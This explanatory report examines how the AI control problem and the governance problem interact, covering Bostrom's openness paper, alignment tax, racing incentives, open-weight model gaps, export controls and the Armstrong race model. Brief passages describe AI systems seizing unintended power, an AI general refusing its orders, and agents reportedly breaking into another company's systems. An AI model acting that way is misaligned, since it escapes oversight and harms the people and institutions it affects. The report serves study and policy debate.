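# How the AI control problem and the AI governance problem affect each other

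## The control problem, the governance problem and how they connect

The AI control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The AI governance problem is how to get the people and institutions that build and direct advanced AI to do so for the common good. Computer scientists do most of the work on control, while governance involves lawyers, economists, officials and company boards. But the two problems affect each other. A safety technique protects nobody if developers decline to use it, and a treaty against dangerous systems is hard to keep without a way to tell which systems are dangerous.

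The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, set out both problems in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a paper on whether AI developers should publish their code and findings. He was writing about extremely advanced AI, meaning systems at or above the general level of human intelligence. He defined the control problem as the task of building AI systems that "do what their designers intend". The other problem was political. He called it the governance problem in a talk the same year, and described it as how to reach a situation in which the individuals or institutions that such AI empowers use it to promote the common good.

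Bostrom's wording separates obedience from goodness, so a weapon that hits exactly what its owner aims at poses no control problem, however bad the owner's intentions. Earlier usage was looser. A case study of his institute's work, written for REF, Britain's periodic assessment of university research, describes the control problem of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the question of how to make superintelligent machines beneficial instead of harmful. That description combines the two problems. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses "governance" to cover the actions of states and also the norms and arrangements that come from technology firms, investors and campaign groups.

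The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) that some researchers now use "AI control" for a narrower programme, associated with the group Redwood Research, that tries to deny an AI system any option of causing a catastrophe. This report uses the term in Bostrom's broader sense, which also covers the system's motives.

Bostrom gave the talk that named the interaction on 7 January 2017, at a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. According to the programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), speakers in the session were asked what outcomes are likely if someone develops human-level general AI, and what people can do now to make a good outcome more probable. Bostrom's slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, answer the first question with "superintelligence" and the second with three tasks: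 solve intelligence, solve scalable control (control that keeps working as systems grow more capable) and solve the governance problem. Under control he listed eleven technical research directions, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction. Under governance he put an ellipsis, and then a question mark over openness. He saw openness as the link between the problems, since developers who share everything give up the lead they could have used for safety work.

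### What it takes to solve the control problem

A solution to the control problem will do the world good only if a control method exists, developers can afford it, every developer that matters uses it, and the systems it makes obedient serve acceptable ends. Solving the problem therefore takes more than a single event like proving a theorem, though people often speak of it that way.

Carlsmith's definition of a solution is mostly about whether a method exists. He counts the "alignment problem" as solved once people have built superintelligent AI agents and can safely benefit from their main useful abilities, without a "loss of control" along the way. By loss of control he means that AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers intended them to seek, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. He deliberately does not require a solution to work for the most powerful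 systems that anyone could ever build, or to last forever. He reasons that people who had got this far would have safe, superintelligent help with whatever remained.

The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines an alignment tax, or safety tax, as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting people to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it through technical work.

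Whether a developer can bear a given tax depends on the competition as well as on the method. If a safety method adds three months to a project, a developer with a year's lead can absorb the delay easily, but one whose nearest follower is a month behind would lose first place. Carlsmith therefore separates "fully competitive" safety, which lets its users keep up with even extremely incautious rivals, from "adequately competitive" safety, which is competitive enough, given the rivals who actually exist, that no loss of control results. His definition includes only the adequate kind. Whether a method meets this looser standard depends partly on politics, because anything that calms the competition lets more methods meet it.

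Developers may not use safety methods even when they are affordable. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* describes each developer by its capability frontier and its safety range. The capability frontier is set by the most powerful systems the developer has built so far, and the safety range extends to the most powerful systems it could build safely. A developer is out of danger as long as its frontier stays inside its range. Three things keep it there: safety progress, which widens the range; risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be; and capability restraint, the ability to hold back when the next step would be unsafe. Carlsmith points out that when there are several developers, one may be careful and another careless, and each has reason to take more risk because it worries that another will gain power or market share.

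Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a race, developers invest less in safety research, are less willing to accept delays for installing and testing control methods, and can no longer rely on methods that slow a system down or take a lot of computing power. In the month of the Asilomar talk, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, also warned of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety, and called it a hard problem once national governments are involved. Dafoe later put the remark on a slide about corner-cutting.

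A solution may also arrive too late or in the wrong place. Carlsmith concedes that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue system was already loose elsewhere or less careful developers held most of the power.

A controlled AI system can serve good or bad ends. Carlsmith's definition of success requires only that some humans be in a position to realise the benefits of superintelligent AI, so it is compatible with a totalitarian regime using that AI mainly for bad purposes. He gives the example of a dictator who hands the army to an AI general. The general has not gone rogue if it invades a neighbouring country as the dictator intended, but it has if it ignores the dictator's orders or refuses to hand the army back.

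Whether a control method exists is the only purely technical question here. Whether developers adopt it and what ends the AI serves depend on people. Engineers can lower the safety tax, but rivals and regulators determine how large a tax a developer can bear.

### What it takes to solve the governance problem

A governance arrangement needs someone with the authority to set rules for developers and the ability to observe what developers do and enforce the rules. The arrangement must also last as long as the danger does.

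Authority over AI developers is easiest to find within a country. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because states ordinarily solve coordination problems that private actors will not. He thinks it reasonable to forbid a developer to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards, with a supporting case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. No equivalent authority exists between countries. Treaties, inspection bodies and export controls can partly make up for this. Carlsmith is unsure whether a body with the powers of a world government would be desirable, even if it substantially lowered the risk from AI, because it would concentrate power.

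Regulators start to need engineers when they have to observe what developers are building. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, because frontier AI currently depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. But a chip count shows only roughly what a developer could train. To judge whether a system is safe, inspectors need a test that the system cannot fool and a theory of what the result means, and both must come from control research. A law that requires developers to prove their systems safe depends on somebody knowing what would count as proof. Carlsmith similarly observes that risk evaluation overlaps with safety progress, because learning to make systems safe is closely tied to learning to tell when they are safe.

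Enforcement is partly technical too. Bostrom and colleagues mention one way the world might guard against a technology that lets small groups do enormous harm, which is monitoring good enough to detect a destructive use in time to intercept it. Carlsmith considers, among other measures, an agreement between countries to build their data centres so that they are open to attack, which would let each country stop the other if cooperation breaks down.

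How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on what its parties want. Carlsmith thinks it is too gloomy to treat AI competition, as people often do, as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. In his example of a race between two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes, in which case the world order that follows is a compromise between the two. Your country should rush if the rival does, but if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

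Suppose a surviving world that your country leads is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. If both wait, the result is worth 0.9 times the value of the compromise, so waiting is better whenever you value the compromise at more than about 0.56. If both sides value it that highly, neither wants to be the first to break the agreement. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side mainly needs assurance that the other is still waiting, which makes observation more important and punishment less so. Carlsmith adds that the conclusion depends on beliefs. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does, and would not want the agreement. Convincing evidence about how hard control is would therefore change governments' incentives.

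The remaining question is how long a slowdown can last. A developer that slows down alone to work on safety can do so only for as long as its lead lasts. A worldwide pause could last longer, but Carlsmith classes it as a "waystation", a point from which people still have to plan a route to somewhere better. The rules of a pause also have to leave room for safety research. Some of that research involves working with capable systems, so a total ban would delay the work that most of its supporters want time for.

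### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The table below shows the possibilities. In it, "control solved" means only that a working method exists, and "governance solved" means that an arrangement is in place that has the authority to set rules, can monitor and enforce them, and can last.

| | Governance solved | Governance unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Control solved | Developers use the method, and the systems serve ends that most people can accept. The world gets the benefits of advanced AI. | Competition may leave the method unused. Where developers do use it, systems obey whoever runs them, including people who want to seize power. |
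| Control unsolved | A halt, or strict limits. No catastrophe while the arrangement holds, at the price of many of the benefits. | Developers race to build systems that nobody can control. Loss of control is the likely end. |

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient. Whether solving either problem is necessary or sufficient depends on the outcome one has in mind. If the outcome is safety together with the benefits of advanced AI, which Carlsmith calls "victory", only the top left cell of the table offers it, so both solutions are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. If the outcome is only to avoid losing control, a halt also counts, which Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure". Governance is then sufficient for as long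 as the halt lasts, and a control method is not necessary. A fair amount of the disagreement about whether humanity "needs" to solve the control problem may come from people having different outcomes in mind.

The entries are typical outcomes, and there could be exceptions. A developer with a working method and a long lead might behave well even if nobody forces it to. A world that forbids superintelligent agents might still get many of their expected benefits by other means. Carlsmith suggests AI systems that are not agents, agents with narrow abilities, and enhanced human thinking, but acknowledges that these may be slower or more expensive.

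### The view that either solution would do

One school of thought holds that fully solving either the control problem or the governance problem would probably be enough. There are good arguments for both halves of this view.

A world with good enough governance would not need a method for controlling superintelligence. It could agree not to build dangerous AI, and could stop anyone from building it for as long as it chose. Having solved one of the hardest coordination problems imaginable, it could presumably solve many easier ones too, and grow richer and happier through good policy and other technology.

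The argument from control starts with who would hold the first fully controllable superintelligence, most likely researchers at large companies. People who take this view mostly trust such researchers to direct the system toward something like what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, since sharing takes little generosity when there is more than enough for everyone. The system could then help repair politics. Many coordination failures persist because the parties cannot see far enough ahead or find a deal that suits them all, and advisers much cleverer than any human might help them do both. Carlsmith, who does not believe that solving control is enough on its own, still cares most about what he calls "transition benefits", which include superintelligent help with governance and with making the next generation of systems safe.

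Someone can hold this view without neglecting either problem. At least one of its defenders says that humanity is on course to solve neither and should work hard on both.

The main difficulty with the argument is that it concerns complete solutions. Governance that can forbid dangerous AI indefinitely is assumed to have the authority to ban it and the ability to detect violations, enforce the ban and keep it in place. A control method that repairs politics is assumed to be used by someone who wants politics repaired. Critics of the claim that solving control would solve governance answer that company leaders, under pressure from markets and politicians, have more say than researchers over what a system is for. They also object to relying so much on the character of whoever is in charge. Timing is another problem, because people could use moderately capable AI to take over a company or a country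 before any superintelligence exists to help prevent it, and would then own the superintelligence when it was built.

Partial solutions are more realistic, and they make the two problems harder to separate. A cheap safety method needs only a little regulation, and a strong regulator can impose an expensive one, but a weak regulator can achieve very little with an expensive method. The next eight cases test both halves of the view. An international halt is the hardest test of governance alone, and obedient systems controlled by people who would misuse them are the hardest test of control alone.

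### Safety as a continuing institutional task

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT working on technical AI governance (SCAI, *Stephen Casper*, 2025), raised a more basic objection in 2025. He argued that talk of "solving" either problem suggests a decisive moment after which the matter closes, and he expects no such moment. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, he reasons, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks spreading is much more likely, because power is deeply embedded in institutions that resist overthrow and because earlier transformative technologies have spread. Once AI has spread, he expects that some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

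Casper argues that alignment is sufficient for safety only if the combined effects of many systems interacting with society cause no catastrophe, and if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both conditions. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where engineers have nearly solved the equivalent of the control problem, since reactors make electricity and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. The world is still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. He adds that better alignment can make some things worse by speeding up AI development and by giving people who want to do harm a more reliable tool. He wants the AI safety community to focus mainly on government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparation.

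A technical alignment researcher replied in the comments on Casper's essay, agreeing that technical work is not enough but denying that it takes anything away from institutional work. The commenter drew a comparison with biosafety, where inventing the strictest kind of containment laboratory was not a waste even though some laboratories handle dangerous viruses with precautions that are too weak. In the commenter's view, some people should be making strict containment cheaper and easier to use, others should be pressing laboratories to adopt it, and others should be arguing against the riskiest experiments. The commenter held that, to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both invent adequate safety practices and make sure that the relevant developers follow them.

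The reply is right that each kind of work makes the other more valuable, but in the short run they can compete for money and talented people. Casper's complaint is largely about how these are divided. He answered that he was glad strict containment exists, and that he was addressing the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thinks give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. Carlsmith has argued the opposite case against campaigners who want the safety community to give up on technical work and promote restraint almost exclusively. He supports significant effort toward restraint, but also thinks that learning how to make AI systems safe is worth serious effort even if it proves difficult.

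The argument over allocation rests on a technical disagreement. Casper thinks it more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment, which would make institutions the bottleneck. The commenter expects future systems to differ from present ones in ways that make them much harder to align.

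## Open development: when sharing AI research leaves no time for safety work

Bostrom's 2017 paper explains how openness can take away the lead a developer needs for safety work. He used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code into the public domain as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. Much of the field worked roughly this way at the time. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the newly founded OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

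Bostrom expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, because free software spreads useful technology at little cost. But he worried about the final stage before superintelligence.

### What a small lead rules out

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More groups can then work close to the state of the art, and the gap between the leader and the next group shrinks. In his Asilomar slides, Bostrom guessed that the leader would be ahead by a couple of years if developers share little, a few months if they share a lot, and not at all if they share everything.

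A developer with a small lead risks losing it by pausing for safety work. Engineers may be able to invent or install part of a control method only when the rest of the system is highly developed, because that part depends on the system's details. Bostrom supposed that this takes six months of extra work after the AI is otherwise fully functional. In a tight race, a developer that stops for six months may lose the lead to a less careful one, along with any influence over what happens next. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

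A developer with a small lead also cannot use a safety method that lowers performance, because it would fall behind. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The slowdown might last only until somebody finds a more efficient method. A developer with a long lead could accept it and use the time to arrange enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the faster, unsafe kind.

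### The arithmetic of leads and delays

Simple arithmetic can illustrate how much these examples require, though Bostrom gave no formula and the growth rate is an assumption. If the leading project is L years ahead, it can delay by d years without falling behind as long as d ≤ L.

For a slowdown, suppose that the performance of the best systems grows g-fold each year. A safety method that divides performance by k puts its user back to where the frontier stood t years ago, where g^t = k. Solving for t gives

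t = ln k / ln g

With k = 100 and g = 10, the slowdown costs two years of lead. A developer that needs the extra work and also suffers the slowdown has to pay for both, so the full condition is

d + ln k / ln g ≤ L

The table applies this to Bostrom's three guesses, taking "a few months" as three and assuming tenfold growth.

| Lead | Six months of extra work | Largest slowdown the lead can cover, with no other delay |
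|---|---|---|
| Two years | Affordable, with 18 months left over | 100-fold |
| Three months | Three months too long | 1.8-fold |
| None | Not affordable | None |

Even a two-year lead does not cover both of Bostrom's examples together. After six months of extra work, the remaining 18 months would pay for a slowdown of about 32-fold. Faster progress makes a handicap cheaper, though. If systems improved a hundredfold a year, the hundredfold slowdown would cost one year instead of two, while a six-month pause would still cost six months. (OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were far shorter than that.)

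The leader's time for safety work depends on its lead over the nearest developer who would skip that work. If the closest follower would stop for the same six months, the leader loses no ground to it by stopping. The arithmetic also treats each developer's caution as fixed, whereas in equilibrium models of racing, developers choose how careful to be in response to one another.

### What openness gains

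Openness has advantages too. It tightens competition, which makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Who gains influence from open development depends on what limits progress. Open algorithms favour those who already have wealth and political power if the limit is computing power, because they can buy or control the hardware. Openness helps small groups if all that is missing is one last clever idea. Bostrom shows why with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic, in which each researcher has key ideas at random at a constant rate. For illustration, suppose that a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea in the time available. Ten researchers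 working together then have a 63% chance. If development is secret and success takes three ideas, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed.

Openness also reduces the chance of a singleton, a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom's definition requires only that the world has solved its major coordination problems, so a singleton could be a tyranny or an arrangement in which many people's wishes shape the future. He therefore treats capture by a small group as separate from the formation of a singleton, and thinks losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic.

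The clearest benefit of openness for the control problem is help from outsiders. Outsiders can make a system more capable as well as safer, but Bostrom suggests that safety would benefit more from their help. Developers get less objective feedback about safety than about capability, so they can deceive themselves about it more easily, which leaves outside critics more errors to correct. Safety is also a public good, and outsiders are more likely than insiders to work on it for unselfish reasons. An exceptionally conscientious developer might lose by admitting less conscientious helpers, though Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are exceptional whether or not they are.

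Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. In a later model by Gan, ideal openness would slow a race.

Some of these gains do not require publishing code. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. The danger comes from sharing science and code late in the race. His slides recommended "openness for now", while leading groups prepare to pool their research and stop sharing it more widely until that is safe. He recognised that this plan has a weakness, because a developer that can stop sharing at the critical moment has not made a credible commitment to share.

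Bostrom judged that a tighter race, on balance, makes both the control problem and the governance problem worse for someone who mainly wants to reduce the risk of human extinction. He thought it more plausible that a tight race is desirable for someone who prioritizes people now alive, since it raises their chance of getting some of the benefits.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Spreading AI systems widely could end in catastrophe even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Bostrom's slides introduced the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology, offence strongly dominates defence. Any small group of reasonably competent people with access to that technology could then destroy the world, whatever everyone else did afterwards. He listed biotechnology and nanotechnology as possible examples, with question marks.

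Bostrom later wrote a full paper on the idea. According to the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he asks whether the urn of possible inventions contains a "black ball", and he describes a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which it turns out that people can make nuclear weapons from common materials. Governments can guard a small number of enrichment plants, but they could not watch every workshop.

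Superintelligent AI could discover a technology like this and explain to its owner how to use it. The outcome would then depend on the least responsible owner. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing the catastrophe, whether through malice, blackmail, war or accident. With ten independent owners, the world has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe that year. With 10,000, the chance is about 37%. A better control method would not improve these odds much, because most of the danger comes from systems doing what their owners want. Having fewer owners would help, as would much stronger policing and global governance, which is why Bostrom worries about losing the chance of a singleton.

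The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In his own post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that people often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and so on, but says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of these harms. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. There is now some evidence on the cost of hacking. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, reports in *Open-weight models* that in an October 2026 test, a freely downloadable model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The test measures what attackers could do, though, while Hanson was asking about the damage they actually do.

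### Whether many AI systems would check one another

Some people argue for openness on the grounds that if many AI systems of similar ability existed under different owners, any system that escaped control would have to contend with all the others. Bostrom considers this argument "quite problematic" because the existence of many AI systems does not guarantee that any of them will protect human interests. He points out that many modern humans once competed with one another, and this did little to protect the other hominid species that shared the planet with them.

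The systems might also fail together. Open development makes it more likely that they all contain the same control flaw, because laboratories can copy or slightly modify one code base instead of writing their own. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of a control failure. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they all come from one shared flaw. Systems that work properly on their own can also interact badly, as simple trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in under an hour.

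Bostrom describes assumptions under which a balance of power among AI systems could work. Systems with the same design but different goals might compete for human customers, much as companies do. But companies behave tolerably partly because a state makes them obey the law. If no state is strong enough to do this to AI systems, he thinks a closer comparison might be 17th-century Europe, with the AI systems as the stronger states and human populations as small principalities looking for a protector. A balance of power would also not protect a vulnerable world, where by definition the defenders cannot stop the attack.

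### How large the leads are now

The gaps between the top developers are small. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another in late May 2026. Epoch also found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed models. At that rate, four points would be roughly two months, though the uncertainty in the individual scores is larger than the differences between them.

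A two-month lead would not cover Bostrom's six months of extra work. Yet these companies mostly keep their best models closed, so openness may be enough to produce a tight race, but it is not necessary for one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that competitors catch up partly because researchers gossip and change employers, and partly because laboratories put more effort into copying a result once another has shown it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

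If all the closed developers agreed to wait for a safety method, they could wait only until open-weight developers caught up, unless those developers also joined the agreement. Estimates put open-weight models about three to ten months behind closed ones.

Epoch's four-month average covers January to May 2026 and is slightly larger than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. Its method is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. On a stricter test, the gap is six months. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka made a more recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He calculated on 3 December that a closed model had reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight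 model, Amazon's Ergo, the figure was 177 days.

Tests that developers cannot practise on tend to show larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models in an evaluation that included two tests it considered uncontaminated. Epoch acknowledges that its figure may be too low, both for this reason and because closed developers do not always release their most capable models. If the higher estimates are right, a united group of closed developers could take Bostrom's six months and still be slightly ahead, but the lower estimates would not leave them enough time.

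The slowdown formula also applies to these gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. A safety method that cut closed models' task length by a factor of only 1.74 would therefore erase their lead over open models.

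### Safeguards after the weights are public

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, ban people who misuse it, correct weaknesses and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. A safety method that depends on such training is therefore optional for every user of an open-weight model, even if the original developer applied it carefully.

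AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare. In mid-2026, it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different set of tests and estimated that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, was six to seven months behind.

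Anthropic used this preparation time in spring 2026, when it gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing the model, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also had strong cyberattack abilities and only weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, the episode suggests that a lead of a few months can be useful even when it is too short to finish a control method.

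### The case for open weights

The strongest case for open weights is that they give people control over the technology they depend on. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that works offline on a phone. Mozilla argues that these users could not have rented such tools from a large company, and that nobody can take the tools away. Open models are also cheaper. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three index points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much.

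AISI worries about misuse but agrees that the benefits of open-weight models are real. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no provider can change or withdraw the model they have built on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights. This supports Bostrom's point about outside help, because outside interpretability researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model but usually not those of a closed one.

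Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated and says developers should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

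Their disagreement is a smaller version of the question behind the vulnerable world hypothesis. If defenders can generally keep up, wide access mostly protects against concentrated power. If they cannot, each release of a sufficiently dangerous model adds a risk that nobody can later remove. The answer probably differs between fields, and the speech and farming models are far from dangerous. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

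### Chip controls and the attempt to widen the gap

Governments can also affect the gap by controlling hardware. Bostrom expected computing power to matter more once everyone had the same algorithms, and Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer with less computing power can partly make up the difference by training its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic.

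US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers could get around export controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud. Export controls alone do not stop a company from renting chips that stay in another country, so a government that wants to widen the gap also needs rules on remote access.

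With less computing power, Chinese developers might take longer between releases. That would widen the gap, because an open-weight model falls further behind each day until its successor arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and its models were as far behind at release as they are now, going from six months between releases to twelve would add about three months to the average gap.

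Export controls on chips have limits as a way to gain time for safety work. They do not restrict American open-weight developers such as Amazon, whose best model is only about six months behind. They also do not lengthen one American company's lead over another, which is about two months and is the tighter constraint on a developer that wants to pause alone. Epoch expects the controls to keep the gap with China from narrowing much for two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips. A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader spends the extra time on safety work rather than on getting further ahead.

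## Race models: why a known safety method may go unused

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known game-theoretic model of an AI race, in which each team's caution depends on that of its rivals. Every team in the model already knows how to build a completely safe AI. Any shortfall in safety is therefore a failure of governance, because it results from competition between the teams and not from a gap in their knowledge.

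### The Armstrong model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

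μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, differences in capability are usually much larger than one point. If μ is close to 0, the teams are about equally capable and the least careful one wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

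Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was. All the teams then face the same decision, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, two things change:

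- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own victory is worth s to it and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth se. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, the formula gives a number above 1, and the teams simply choose total safety.

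With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. All five would be better off if they all chose total safety (s = 1), because each would then have a 20% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 8% in equilibrium. But total safety is not stable, because any team can gain by cutting its own safety. If one team drops to 0.9 while the other four stay at 1, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 25%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 20% to 22.5%. The teams stop cutting only at 0.4, where a further cut would lower a team's chance of winning without a disaster.

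Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Mergers also reduce the number of teams. With two teams instead of five, there is no risk in this example even at maximum enmity, because μ equals en and both teams choose total safety.

### What the teams know about one another

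The teams behave differently when they have some information. If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

A strong team can take precautions and still be likely to win, while a weak team has its best chance of winning if it cuts them. The chance of disaster, averaged over the possible winners, is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is at most en − e + 1. With n = 2 teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance is 1 − 4/6, or 1/3.

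If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up has to choose a level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or total safety if Δ is larger than e. When μ is at least e, the average chance of disaster is

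1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n)

With the same two teams, this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, all with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
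| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

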